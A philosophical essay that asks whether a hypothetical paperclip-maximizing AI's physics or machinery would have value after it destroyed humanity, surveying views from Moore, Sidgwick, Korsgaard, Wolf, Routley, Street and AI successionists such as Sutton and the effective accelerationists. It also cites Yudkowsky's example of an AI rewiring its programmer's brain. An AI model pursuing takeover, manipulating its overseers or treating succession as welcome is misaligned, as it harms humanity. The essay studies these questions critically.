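Someone who controls both switches should flip only A if they want happiness, which gives +3, and flip both if they want misery, which gives −3. Flipping A therefore looks like a convergent means. But if the person who wants happiness will control B, an enemy who controls A will leave A alone to limit the result to +1.

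Whichever of the two controls both switches wants A flipped, but flipping it only makes the outcome larger, whether good or bad. If each is equally likely to control both switches, the expected amount of happiness is (3 − 3)/2 = 0 when they flip A and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 when they have to leave it alone, so flipping A adds nothing on average.

Knowledge is partly like switch A, because it makes an agent better at whatever it is already doing. A perfectionist will reply that knowledge is also good apart from its uses. The example of the switches doesn't count against this reply, since it concerns only happiness. But it does suggest that the perfectionist needs grounds for the claim other than how many agents want knowledge.

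### Where human curiosity came from

The best argument that universal means can be good in themselves comes from the history of human values. Many people want to understand distant galaxies and abstract mathematics for the sake of understanding. Curiosity presumably spread because ancestors who explored and learned were more likely to survive and have children. Sex, food, health and status may have become ends in a similar way. If a thing's origin as a means shows that it is not worth wanting for its own sake, the same is true of the understanding that curious people seek. If the origin does not matter, critics cannot dismiss the AI's knowledge for having begun as a means.

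This reply does defeat one careless objection, that the AI's physics is worthless merely because it arose as something useful. By the same reasoning, most of what humans care about would be worthless too.

But natural selection does not literally want anything. When biologists say that curiosity is "for" survival, they mean that it spread because of its effects. A child who takes apart a clock is not using curiosity as a means to having grandchildren, whereas the AI has a plan in which physics is a step. The human example therefore shows that something can be an end for a creature even though it once served a biological function. The maximizer has not gone through any such change. If it came to want physics for its own sake, it would be like the curious child, but its physics would no longer be a byproduct good.

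Selection probably also gave people a taste for revenge and a suspicion of outsiders, because these were sometimes useful to their ancestors. If a thing became good in itself when people came to want it as an end rather than a means, revenge would be good in itself. Someone who thinks curiosity is good and revenge isn't must be relying on some other difference between them, perhaps that knowledge puts a mind in touch with reality. Anyone who has that reason no longer needs the story about origins.

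The reply is also risky for perfectionists, because pressing the point about origins could weaken the case for knowledge as a final good, which the argument for byproduct goods needs. Some philosophers argue that an evolutionary explanation of a moral belief should make people less confident in it if they would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Creatures that survive by learning could be expected to prize learning, and later to believe that knowledge is good in itself. A perfectionist can answer that evolution also explains why people are good at arithmetic, and nobody doubts arithmetic for that reason. But miscounting nearby lions is dangerous, so evolution would have favored accurate arithmetic. Being wrong about the final value of cosmology carries no similar danger.

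### Selection, successors and what they would have to be like

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses the history of human values for a different purpose, to predict what powerful AIs will want. The essayist accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality, but doubts that the goal of making paperclips would survive in an AI that reflects on itself, improves itself and competes with others. The idea of a paperclip comes from everyday human life, and the AI would have to keep translating it into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to keep wanting paperclips after realizing that the goal was an accident of its training. In a ruthless competition, it might lose to systems that wanted greater capability directly.

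The essayist takes some human examples as a sign that goals become broader and more abstract as thinking improves, and the examples are suggestive. People invented birth control and built monasteries, neither of which seems aimed at having as many descendants as possible. An urge to explore the next valley eventually led to maps of the cosmic microwave background.

One reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essayist answered that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Another reader doubted that selection is always the main influence on final goals, particularly over limited periods or when other powerful optimizers interfere.

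The essay also treats the case of an AI that defeats all its rivals and locks in its goal as the crux. Such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, supervise its copies and prepare for threats that it could not fully predict. That gives it a good reason to keep doing research, but it can do all of this for the sake of paperclips. The competitive pressure that was supposed to turn the means into an end is weakest when one AI has no rivals left and has filled several galaxies with factories.

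The essayist grants that human values may be fragile but questions whether value as such is. If value means richer thought, agency, understanding and beauty, the essayist argues, it is far from obvious that only human brains could steer toward it. This may be right, but the argument starts from an account of what is valuable rather than deriving one from the fact that AIs would converge on intelligence. And if AIs came to want intelligence for its own sake, their discoveries would be the achievements of minds that cared about them.

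Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, is closer to Tyler's talk of energy. In its early manifesto, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author known as Bayeslord claim that physics favors civilizations that capture and use more free energy, and they urge people to go along with this tendency. The movement doesn't require future minds to be biological, although the manifesto mentions spreading consciousness as well as intelligence to the stars. If consciousness matters separately from energy use, a civilization that used enormous amounts of energy but felt nothing would lack something important. If it doesn't, the movement's supporters still have to explain why people should promote what physics favors.

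Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that AIs will inevitably succeed humans, because the most intelligent agents will gain the most resources and power in the long run. He sees this as part of a transition from things that replicate, such as animals, to things that somebody designs, and he thinks people could take pride in it. Succession could be inevitable even if the successors were worthless. Whether people should be proud of it depends on what the successors are like, and judging that requires a standard other than their ability to gain resources and power.

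Daniel Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur, tries to provide such a standard. He calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He requires it to be conscious and autopoietic, meaning that it keeps developing new powers and new forms of life and value. A paperclip maximizer that felt nothing would fail the first requirement, and even a conscious one would probably fail the second, because all its new powers would still serve the same goal.

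### Convergence as a cause

The first premise of the argument for byproduct goods uses convergence only to predict what an optimizer would produce. The argument does not assume that a means is good because every agent wants it. If the AI's physics is good, it is good because it is knowledge, or because it has some other feature that is valuable according to a theory of value.

One can separate these two roles by imagining different facts about convergence. Suppose that only one optimizer needed physics. If convergence were what made physics good, this optimizer's discoveries would have no value, however deep they were. A perfectionist would say that they were rarer but just as good. Or suppose that nearly every optimizer needed aluminum. On the convergence view, a heap of aluminum would then be good in itself, which a perfectionist would deny.

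Convergence could still matter a great deal to the perfectionist because of its effects. If knowledge is good for its own sake, the fact that many different AIs would seek it makes a future without humans more likely to contain something good. But those AIs would also mine asteroids, guard their factories and perhaps destroy their rivals for the same reason they would do physics, as a means to their goals. Someone who finds value only in the physics has to explain what makes it different from the other activities.

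## What "value requires a valuer" can mean

Someone who doubts that the paperclip AI's physics is good might say that value requires a valuer. Humans have died out and the AI cares about physics only as a tool, so nobody is left to make the physics good. If this is right, it refutes the premise that a thing can be good even if nobody values it for its own sake. But the slogan can mean at least four things, which lead to different conclusions about the physics.

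"Value requires a valuer" might mean that a thing is good only if somebody in the same world values it. It might mean that a thing is good if suitable valuers would value it, whether or not any exist. It might mean that value comes from the attitudes of valuers, who can judge worlds they don't live in. Or it might mean that whatever is good must be good for somebody.

| What the slogan means | Is the paperclip AI's physics good for its own sake? |
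|---|---|
| Somebody in that world has to value it | No, because the AI values it only as a means |
| Suitable valuers would value it | Yes, if they would prize such physics for its own sake |
| Value comes from valuers, who may live elsewhere | Yes, if the people judging that world approve of the physics for its own sake |
| It has to be good for somebody | Only if it benefits the AI or some other being |

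Realists can think the physics is good even if no one, real or imagined, values it, and still hold that every good thing has to benefit someone.

### Valuers inside the world

A blog post, Secular Frontier's *An Incompatible-Properties Argument against Objective Values*, offers a short argument that objective value is a contradiction, like a married bachelor:

1. A thing is valuable only if someone values it.
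2. A thing is objectively valuable only if its value does not depend on anyone's valuing it.
3. So nothing can be objectively valuable.

The blogger mentions the obvious objection that "valuable" can mean either "valued by someone" or "worth valuing". The first premise is trivially true if it means "valued by someone", but realists mean "worth valuing". The blogger is not confident that the premise is true and doesn't claim that the argument succeeds.

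McShane (2007), in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, prefers the second sense. She argues that when we call something valuable, we partly mean that it deserves to be valued. People can value things that don't deserve it and overlook things that do.

The argument also has a gap. Suppose an all-knowing God values every good thing because it is good. Every valuable thing would then have a valuer, as the first premise requires, but its value would not depend on God's attitude. The conclusion needs a stronger first premise, that things are valuable because someone values them, which realists deny.

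Suppose one human survives on a remote asteroid, learns about the AI's physics and is filled with wonder. If a thing is good only while somebody in the same world values it, a galaxy's worth of science becomes good when this person learns about it and stops being good when they die. It is hard to believe that the value of so much science could depend on one person, which is another reason to doubt that value needs a valuer in the same world.

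### Judging a world from outside

Subjectivists don't have to accept this result. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, distinguishes the source of value from its object. Subjectivists claim that the attitudes of valuers are the only source of value, but this doesn't imply that only valuers or their states of mind have value.

O'Neill's example is an emotivist, who thinks that moral statements express attitudes instead of stating facts. He writes "H!" for a cheer and "B!" for a boo. An emotivist can cheer for a future that no human will see:

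H!(Rain forests exist after the extinction of the human species)

One can do the same for the paperclip future:

H!(An AI works out the laws of physics after humans have died out)

B!(An AI wipes out humanity to make paperclips)

A person can have both attitudes. The forum commenter who preferred the paperclip AI to an empty universe because of its scientific triumphs seems to have had the first. Somebody else could be indifferent to the AI's physics, and emotivism gives neither of them a reason to change their mind. Realism doesn't settle the matter either. W. D. Ross was a realist, but he thought a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself.

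The same distinction shaped a long dispute in environmental ethics. J. Baird Callicott held that humans are the source of all value but that other things can be its "locus", as Svoboda (2011) reports in *Why there is no Evidence for the Intrinsic Value of Non-humans*. A person can value a giant sequoia for itself rather than for timber or tourism. Holmes Rolston objected that this view places no value in the tree itself. In *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* (Rolston 1994), he argued that if things become valuable only when humans attend to them, then trilobites, which died out long before humans arrived, were only potentially valuable.

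The philosopher Robert Elliot offered subjectivists a way to avoid this. In his theory, a thing has intrinsic value relative to a valuer if that valuer approves of it because of its properties. The valuer doesn't have to live at the same time as the thing, or even in the same possible world. Trilobites could therefore have been valuable in their own time because of attitudes people have now, and rain forests could be valuable after people are gone. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, cites Elliot's theory as one that makes intrinsic value depend on valuers, and warns against confusing the claim that people value a thing with the claim that it has value for them, in the sense of serving their interests.

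Under Elliot's theory, the AI's physics could be good, but only relative to somebody. It has intrinsic value relative to a person who approves of it for its own sake. Relative to the AI, if the AI counts as a valuer, the physics has no intrinsic value and the paperclips have a great deal. Neither the person nor the AI is mistaken. Someone who asks whether the paperclip future would contain anything good may feel that this doesn't answer the question.

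Yudkowsky's view is similar, but he treats "good" as the name of one fixed standard. In a 2008 post, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he imagined an AI whose goal is to give its programmer whatever the programmer wants. If the programmer mildly wants something difficult to provide, the AI can do better by changing the programmer's brain to create a longing for something easy to produce, and then producing a lot of it. If "good" meant whatever people want at the time, this outcome would be very good.

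Yudkowsky concluded that "good" must refer to the standard people use now, including the ways they would correct their judgments if they knew more and thought longer. On this view, changing everyone's brain would change what people called good but not what is good. The paperclip AI does not disagree with people about what is good, because it chooses its actions by a different standard.

If this is right, human extinction doesn't change what is good either. A mountain 3,000 meters high would keep its height if everyone who measured things in meters died. Similarly, the AI's physics could be good even if nobody in that future applied the human standard to it. Whether it is good depends on what the standard implies about knowledge that nobody prizes.

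It is debatable whether this view is a kind of subjectivism, since human minds settle what "good" refers to but not which things are good in each case. Either way, a subjectivist who lets people judge worlds they don't live in cannot defend the fragility thesis just by pointing out that nobody in the paperclip future has human values. The subjectivist also has to show that people today would find almost nothing in that future worth having. Yudkowsky tries to show something like this with his example of discoveries that nobody enjoys. The example relies on a view about which things are good, so someone who values discovery for its own sake could reject it without changing their mind about where value comes from.

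### Value that choosers confer

Korsgaard gives valuers a more active role. In her interpretation of Kant, people confer value on ends by rationally choosing them. Happiness, for example, is good because a person of good will chooses it as an end. She thinks Moore's alternative, that a thing can be good whether or not anyone cares about it, is mysterious.

If every choice of an end conferred value, the AI would make paperclips good by choosing them. Requiring the chooser to have a good will presumably avoids this result. Either way, the AI doesn't confer final value on its physics, because it never chooses physics as an end. It is less clear whether people living now could confer value on the physics by wanting, as an end, that somebody understand the universe after they are gone.

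Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, replies with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love things because they are good, or are things good because the gods love them? An umpire who shouts "Out!" is trying to report what happened to the ball, while a boss who shouts it at an employee makes it true that the employee is out of a job. Korsgaard's choosers are like the boss, and Langton argues that the value they create this way is subjective, whatever Korsgaard calls it.

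Langton's main example is Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in 1791 after a love affair ended. Von Herbert had studied his moral philosophy closely, but she no longer wanted anything and felt superfluous. Langton thinks happiness would have been good for her even though she had stopped valuing it. Korsgaard later came to believe that people also confer value on themselves. This seems to imply that von Herbert lost her own value when she stopped seeing any in herself, a conclusion Langton finds unacceptable.

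A subjectivist could answer that other people valued von Herbert, or that we value her now. But it seems wrong to say that her worth depended on someone valuing her. If even one person would have value in a world where nobody valued them, then value doesn't always require an actual valuer. The example is good evidence for that general premise, but much weaker evidence that physics can be good when nobody values it. Langton's example is persuasive because von Herbert was a person whose life could go well or badly, which isn't true of a theory of physics.

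### Suitable valuers

Philosophers who want value not to depend on anyone's actual attitudes often compare it to color. Grass is green even if everybody is blind, because it would look green to a normal observer in normal light. Similarly, perhaps a thing is good if an ideal observer would approve of it.

O'Neill uses this comparison to distinguish a weak sense of independence from a strong one. A property is independent of valuers in the weak sense if a thing can have it when no valuers exist. It is independent in the strong sense if one can also explain it without mentioning valuers. If greenness and goodness are explained in terms of ideal observers, they are independent only in the weak sense. Weak independence would be enough for the AI's physics to be good in a world where nobody cared about it.

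It is hard to say who the ideal observers are. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer might know all the relevant facts, reason flawlessly, and still value physics only as a tool. If knowledge and clear thinking make an observer ideal, the maximizer seems to qualify, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that other minds with the same abilities could want almost anything. If an ideal observer also needs the right values, the theory's defenders have to explain which values are right without appealing to the observer's approval. With color, we can choose normal human eyesight as the standard and accept that other animals see differently. Choosing normal human attitudes as the standard for value would make the theory very close to Yudkowsky's.

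The ideal observer also has to judge the world without being part of it. O'Neill mentions the conservationist John Muir, who thought that wild mountain parks should have no marks of human work. Putting a human spectator into a wilderness might spoil part of what makes it valuable. Adding a spectator to the AI's physics might instead add value. If we imagine an admirer reading the AI's theories with delight, we are no longer judging physics that nobody prizes.

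### Value with no valuer at all

O'Neill thinks that some goodness is independent of valuers even in the strong sense. A gardener may say that mild winters are good for greenfly, meaning that greenfly thrive in them. This is true whatever the gardener or anyone else feels about greenfly. O'Neill also thinks that a thing can flourish without being alive, as a bureaucracy can even when it makes everyone who works in it miserable.

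If so, perhaps the AI's network of factories can flourish too, and new physics might be good for it. But this would not show that the physics makes the world better. O'Neill points out that people can know exactly what is good for a virus or a dictatorship and still think that it should not flourish. He even denies that the good of a virus has a little weight that other things outweigh. We would need a reason to want such factories to exist before we could conclude that what is good for them is good.

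Rolston comes closer to supplying one. He argues that a plant defends its own life, repairs its injuries and benefits from sunlight, and that this is a kind of value even though plants feel nothing. He also thinks that species and ecosystems can have value of their own. He writes that "a sentient valuer is not necessary for value" and adds that there can be physics without physicists and achievement without achievers.

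There can be "physics without physicists" in the sense that stars behaved as they do long before anyone studied them. But a theory of how stars behave doesn't exist until something works it out. If the value lies in the stars' behavior, the AI adds none by discovering the laws, and it may well do harm by taking the stars apart.

Rolston finds value wherever there is "positive creativity", and above all in the natural history that turned a lifeless planet into one with millions of species. A machine that repairs itself and invents new technology might have some value by this standard. But Rolston praises ecosystems for producing new kinds of things, and the paperclip AI would have destroyed Earth's ecosystems to make more of the same thing.

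Critics also ask how anyone could find out about value that exists independently of minds. Svoboda imagines an explorer, Hubert, who visits two natural worlds that look exactly alike. Some plants and animals have mind-independent value in one world, and none do in the other. Hubert could not work out which world he is in from anything he observes. Svoboda concludes that people have no evidence for such value unless they have a special faculty of intuition, which he thinks they lack.

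Realists in Moore's tradition would deny that there could be two such worlds, because things with the same natural properties must have the same value. Svoboda replies that the description involves no logical contradiction. But realists can deny that such worlds are possible without finding a contradiction in the description. There is no obvious contradiction in describing a liquid that is chemically identical to water but isn't water, yet this gives chemists no reason to doubt that the liquid they study is water. Svoboda's argument would also count against the belief that a person's pain is bad independently of attitudes, so it is no more of a problem for the claim that the AI's physics has value than for the judgments realists are most confident about.

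In 2006, Sharon Street turned the doubt about evolved moral beliefs against realism as a whole. Realists can say that natural selection's influence on human values has nothing to do with the truth about value, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people had ended up with mostly true beliefs about value. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course.

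Alternatively, realists can say that selection favored ancestors who noticed what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is bad science because a simpler explanation exists. Parents who felt strongly that they should look after their children would have left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of valuers.

David Enoch, a realist, answers that our beliefs about value could match the truth even if our ancestors never detected it. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Then selection, which pushed people toward judgments that helped them survive, also pushed them toward judgments that were roughly true. An opponent can object that Enoch assumes a truth about value to explain how people know such truths. Enoch can reply that people also can't defend the reliability of their eyesight without relying on some beliefs about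 the world.

Enoch's reply best supports beliefs about values closely connected with survival, such as health and care for children. It gives less support to the belief that knowing physics is good even when it helps nobody survive. A realist would have to infer that belief from the better-supported ones, and the inference might fail.

But the AI's physics could still be valuable if Street is right. In her view, what is valuable for someone depends on what their own values entail, given the facts. The values of a person who cares deeply about understanding the universe might commit them to welcoming the AI's discoveries, though the paperclip AI's values would not commit it to doing so.

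### Good for whom?

The claim that whatever is good must be good for someone is a more serious threat to the value of the AI's physics. Distant people may approve of the physics, but their approval doesn't satisfy this requirement, because they will be dead when the AI discovers it and it seems to do nothing for them.

In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), Kraut argues that people don't need the idea that some things are simply good. A patient's pain is bad for the patient, and that is reason enough for a doctor to treat it. Kraut says it would seem "chilly" if the doctor acted because pain makes the universe worse. He also thinks the idea can do harm. He suggests that doctors and judges who oppose euthanasia try to protect human life as a good thing without asking whom it is good for.

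A review of *Against Absolute Goodness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the book's examples. People expect doctors and parents to be devoted to particular people, so a doctor or parent who thinks only about goodness in general seems cold. A mathematician who proves theorems because she believes doing so is simply good doesn't seem cold in the same way. The AI's physics is much more like the mathematician's theorems than like the doctor's care for a patient.

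Susan Wolf defends things that are good without being good for anyone. Her example in *Good-for-nothings* (Wolf 2010) is Gerrit Dou, a 17th-century Dutch painter. The Netherlands had so many excellent painters then that if Dou had become a chemist, perhaps nobody would have been worse off. Art lovers would have looked at other paintings and learned just as much. Wolf still thinks it would have been a great shame.

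She admits that Dou's paintings benefit people in an ordinary sense, just as a man who saves a drowning child benefits the child even if somebody else would have jumped in a moment later. Her deeper point is that people benefit from looking at the paintings because the paintings are good. If the benefit were what made them good, the explanation would be circular.

Wolf also argues that if benefits were the source of value, a thing would be good only if its beneficiaries mattered. A swamp may be good for mosquitoes, and an instrument of torture good for a sadist, without either being good overall. But we can judge that Chopin's *Nocturnes* are worth preserving without first deciding whether music lovers are valuable.

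In *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, Bramble reconstructs three arguments from Wolf's address and rejects them all. A critic could resist the argument about explanation by saying that people benefit from Dou's paintings because of the light, the detail and the skill, and that the paintings are good because people benefit. This explanation is not circular, since it does not begin with the goodness of the paintings.

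Even if Wolf is right, her examples don't quite match the paperclip future. Dou's paintings have admirers, and she thinks their quality makes admiration appropriate. That a painting would be just as good if nobody ever saw it is a further claim, and some philosophers who accept impersonal goods think the value of such goods is realized only when someone appreciates them. Still, Wolf gives a reason to doubt that one can dismiss the AI's physics merely by asking whom it benefits.

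### The last man and the great entrepreneur

In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley, who later changed his name to Sylvan, described the last survivor of the collapse of the world system, a man who kills every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. Routley was arguing against a principle he saw as central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The principle permits the killing, because no other people are left to harm. Routley thought the killing was obviously wrong, and that people therefore needed a new ethic.

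Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, shows that the original last man example doesn't prove that nature has intrinsic value, though philosophers often take it to. The example concerns whether an action is wrong, and the principle could be false without natural things having any particular kind of value. The wrongness can't come from their usefulness to future people, since there will be none, but it has several other possible explanations.

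A subjectivist can condemn the last man from our present standpoint, as O'Neill says. O'Neill himself thinks the man lives a worse life than he could, because the best human life includes concern for other living things. Someone who thinks that whatever is good must be good for someone can also object that the killing cuts short lives that could have gone well, as long as plants and animals count. None of these explanations shows that a theory of physics could be good when nobody values it.

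Routley's less famous example in the same paper is much closer to the paperclip future. The last man is now a great entrepreneur who keeps expanding his huge complex of automated factories and farms. Among other things, he makes cars, which he sells to a dummy buyer and soon scraps and recycles, so nobody ever drives one. He uses renewable and recyclable materials, and he doesn't have to wipe out any species. He also greatly prefers higher output, so by some economic measures he is making the world better off.

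Routley expected readers to see something badly wrong with this, although it would be permissible, and perhaps even admirable, under the ethics he was attacking. The example suggests that neither a large output nor a satisfied preference for output makes production worthwhile. That counts against being impressed by the paperclip future only because of its scale, and against the simple subjectivist view that the paperclips are good because the AI wants them.

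But a car is for driving, so it naturally seems pointless when there is nobody to drive it. Perfectionists think knowledge, unlike a car, is worth having even when it has no further use. They can agree that the entrepreneur's cars are worthless and still ask whether the engineering that went into his factories had value. Routley's example doesn't answer this, since he describes the factories as a way of producing goods and doesn't discuss what it took to design them.

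We can adapt the last man thought experiment to test knowledge directly. Suppose that the paperclip AI has finished its work and shut down forever, leaving its complete physics in a vault. The last human finds the vault and, without reading anything, burns the contents for fun. This seems wrong, but perhaps only because it shows contempt for something that took enormous effort to discover. Now suppose that there is no last human, and a meteorite destroys the vault instead. Nobody has shown contempt, and nobody loses anything they wanted or would have used. If the AI's physics was good for its own sake, and went on being good while it lay in the vault, the meteorite has made the universe worse. It is much harder to be confident of this than of the last human's wrongdoing.

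## Whether a good must be experienced: the case of unseen beauty

The vault is a hard case partly because nobody will ever read what is in it. The argument for byproduct goods relies on the premise that a thing can be good even if nobody experiences it. Philosophers have mostly tested this premise on beauty, by asking whether a sunset on a lifeless planet makes the universe any better. The dispute goes back to the 19th century, and one of its two main participants seems to have changed his mind later.

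### Moore's two worlds

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered which things might be good as ends. Apart from the qualities of human beings, he found nothing that seemed good without any relation to consciousness or feeling. People call landscapes good because they are beautiful, but he claimed that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds. He also saw no reason to rank one part of a lifeless universe above another, considered apart from conscious beings.

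Sidgwick allowed that an artist may work without a thought for the people who will see the result, but he thought beautiful things worth producing only as possible objects of contemplation. A painting in a locked cupboard is a possible object of contemplation even if nobody ever opens the cupboard. If possibility were enough, the AI's machinery might also be worth producing, since an alien astronomer could in principle point a telescope at it. But Sidgwick probably meant that a beautiful thing is worth producing because of the chance that somebody will enjoy it. Under the stricter experience requirement, a thing is good only if somebody actually experiences it.

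G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One is as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is as ugly as possible, a single heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If someone could produce one of the two and nothing better was attainable, he thought they would have a duty to produce the beautiful one.

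Moore's example answers Sidgwick's claim that no one would think this rational, because Moore did think so. It is weaker as an argument that unseen beauty is good. The beautiful world would also be better than the ugly one if unseen beauty were neutral and unseen ugliness were bad, with values of, say, 0 and −1. To show that the mere existence of beauty adds something good, as Moore concluded, one has to compare the beautiful world with an empty one. Someone who is sure that mountains are better than filth may have no clear opinion on whether unseen mountains are better than nothing.

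In the paperclip future, the AI gets raw material by taking apart mountains and stars, which are both on Moore's list of beautiful things. So even if unseen beauty has value, the AI may destroy more of it than its factories contain.

### Imagining a world that nobody sees

To find out whether something is good in itself, Moore imagined it existing entirely alone and asked whether its existence would be good. This removes the thing's effects from the judgment. A vaccine, for example, seems very good, but a single vial in an otherwise empty universe does not, because there is no one for it to protect.

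The obvious objection is that nobody can isolate beauty from observers this way, because anyone who imagines the beautiful world observes it in their imagination. The reader pictures a sunset, enjoys the picture, and then judges that the sunset would be good even if nobody saw it.

The 18th-century philosopher George Berkeley used a similar thought to argue that nothing exists unperceived. If you try to conceive of a tree that nobody perceives, he said, you are perceiving it in your mind. Most philosophers reject this argument, because you can imagine a tree without imagining anyone there to perceive it. A novelist can describe an empty house without being in it. Moore can likewise say that the world his readers imagine has no observers in it, even though they are imagining it.

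This answers the charge that the thought experiment is incoherent, but readers' enjoyment could still bias their judgment. Suppose we have only a list of every particle's position in each world, and nobody works out what either world would look like. Hardly anyone would prefer one list to the other. If we then learn that the first list describes mountains and the second filth, we may start to prefer the first. Moore could say we have learned the one fact that matters. A critic could say we have only gained something pleasant to imagine, and the thought experiment can't show which is right.

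Choosing the beautiful world also requires no sacrifice, so even a very weak preference is enough to settle the choice. If creating that world would give one person a mild headache for an hour, and nobody would ever see the result, many people who would otherwise have pressed the button would hesitate. Moore expected something like this, and wrote that in any actual choice, some possible effects on conscious beings would matter more than the mere existence of beauty.

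### What Moore took back

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, Moore said that the most valuable things we know of are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He still thought, as he had with his two worlds, that the mere existence of beauty seemed to have some value. But he now had no doubt that this value was "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty.

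This apparent retreat is consistent with what Moore had already written. In the opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he had said that a beautiful object that nobody is conscious of has comparatively little value, and that people commonly think it has none. The example of the two worlds would refute Sidgwick even if unseen beauty had only a little value. Readers who conclude from it that a universe of unseen beauty would be splendid go well beyond what Moore claimed.

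Moore changed his view in 1912, when he wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He added that nothing seems to be intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling. If both remarks are true, the beautiful world is not good and the heap of filth is not bad, so neither is better than the other. Moore made these remarks at the end of a short book, with little argument and without discussing his earlier example.

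Other philosophers of the time had never shared his earlier view. McTaggart (1908) reported wide agreement that only conscious beings and their states are good or evil, and he found this obviously correct. He pointed out that even philosophers who identify the good with self-realization rather than pleasure look for it only in conscious beings. But he assumed the view in his paper without defending it, and acknowledged that his results depended entirely on it.

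W. D. Ross came closer to giving an argument in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He asked readers to imagine a universe without minds and claimed that they would find nothing in it to call good in itself. He allowed that many goods need a material world, since much of what people know is about matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* reports that his book listed four intrinsic goods, which were virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure. Three are states of mind, and justice, which he understood as happiness in proportion to virtue, is a relation between states of mind. He later added aesthetic activities, which are things people do, rather than beautiful objects themselves.

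Ross's test uses Moore's method and gets the opposite result, so it can't convince anyone who shares Moore's first reaction. Realism can't settle the disagreement, because Moore was a realist too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore seems to have taken it for granted.

### Why enjoyed beauty can be worth more than its parts

Moore thought that enjoyed beauty is an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. On this view, even if seeing a beautiful thing is worth a great deal and the thing alone is worth almost nothing, it doesn't follow that nearly all the value lies in the experience.

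Moore gave no numbers, but some invented ones make the idea clearer. Suppose that a beautiful valley nobody sees is worth 1. A pleasant feeling with no object, such as a drug might produce, is also worth 1. Someone's enjoyment of the real valley is worth 100. The parts add up to 2, so the other 98 units come from the combination:

100 = 1 + 1 + 98

If the person leaves, the value falls from 100 to 1, although the valley has not changed. It also falls to 1 if the valley disappears and only the feeling remains. Losing either one removes 99 units, but this does not show that either is worth 99 by itself. The unseen valley is good in this example, but it is worth almost nothing compared with the whole it could be part of.

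Moore also used this reasoning to separate the experience requirement from hedonism. If nothing is good without experience, the value of the unseen valley drops to 0, but enjoying the valley can still be worth 100 and the drug-induced feeling 1. So a perfectionist can accept the experience requirement without holding that only pleasant feelings matter.

Moore's best illustration is a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which exists. He judged that this universe would be much worse than one in which the person had the same experiences and the scenery and company were real. He attributed the difference partly to the small value of the scenery and the greater value of the companions, and partly to the person's beliefs being true. So a real mountain range, which adds very little value to a universe when nobody sees it, can add a great deal when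 somebody looks at it and correctly believes it is there.

Shepherd describes consciousness in Moore's theory as mainly a subject's access to goodness in the world, or appreciation of it. The word "access" could suggest that all the value exists before anyone perceives it, but Moore did not think that about beautiful objects.

Organic unity also makes better sense of the survivor on the asteroid who learns about the AI's physics and is filled with wonder. It seemed hard to believe that one person could make a galaxy's worth of science good and that their death could make it worthless. On Moore's account, the survivor's wonder and the physics together form a new and valuable whole, and the physics alone keeps whatever small value it had. One person could understand only a tiny part of that science, so most of it would remain outside any such whole.

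### Whether the machinery would be beautiful

Moore proposed that the beautiful is "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". By this definition, a thing is beautiful if admiring it would be good in itself, whether or not it pleases particular people. In Schmidhuber's theory, by contrast, a thing's beauty depends on how briefly an observer can describe it.

By Moore's definition, the AI's machinery could be beautiful. Suppose the AI builds a lattice to hold up its factories, and gives every strut a graceful curve only because that shape saves steel. The lattice is beautiful if it would be good for someone to contemplate those curves with admiration, even though nobody does. The first premise's prediction of beauty could therefore be true of a universe with no observers.

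But the same definition removes much of the reason to think that the beauty makes the universe better. Moore wrote that to call a thing beautiful is to say that it is a necessary element in something good, not that it is itself good. Flour, for example, is a necessary element in good bread but is not good to eat by itself. The definition therefore does not support Moore's further claim that unseen beauty has a little value of its own.

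The definition may also make nearly everything beautiful, including parts of Moore's ugly world, if it requires only that some way of contemplating a thing would be good. A thing can look beautiful at one scale and not at another. A heap of filth might contain mold that looks magnificent under a microscope, and an elegant factory might look like a gray smear from orbit. One could avoid this result by choosing the human eye at ordinary distances as the standard, but it is hard to see why that standard should apply to a galaxy with no humans in it, especially if most of the machinery is microscopic.

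Color causes a similar problem. Moore thought that the good of enjoying beauty usually includes awareness of qualities such as color. If, as some philosophers think, these qualities depend on observers, a sunset that nobody could see would consist only of light of various wavelengths. The problem is less serious for the AI's lattice, because the curve of a strut doesn't depend on observers.

### Raz, Parfit and Kagan

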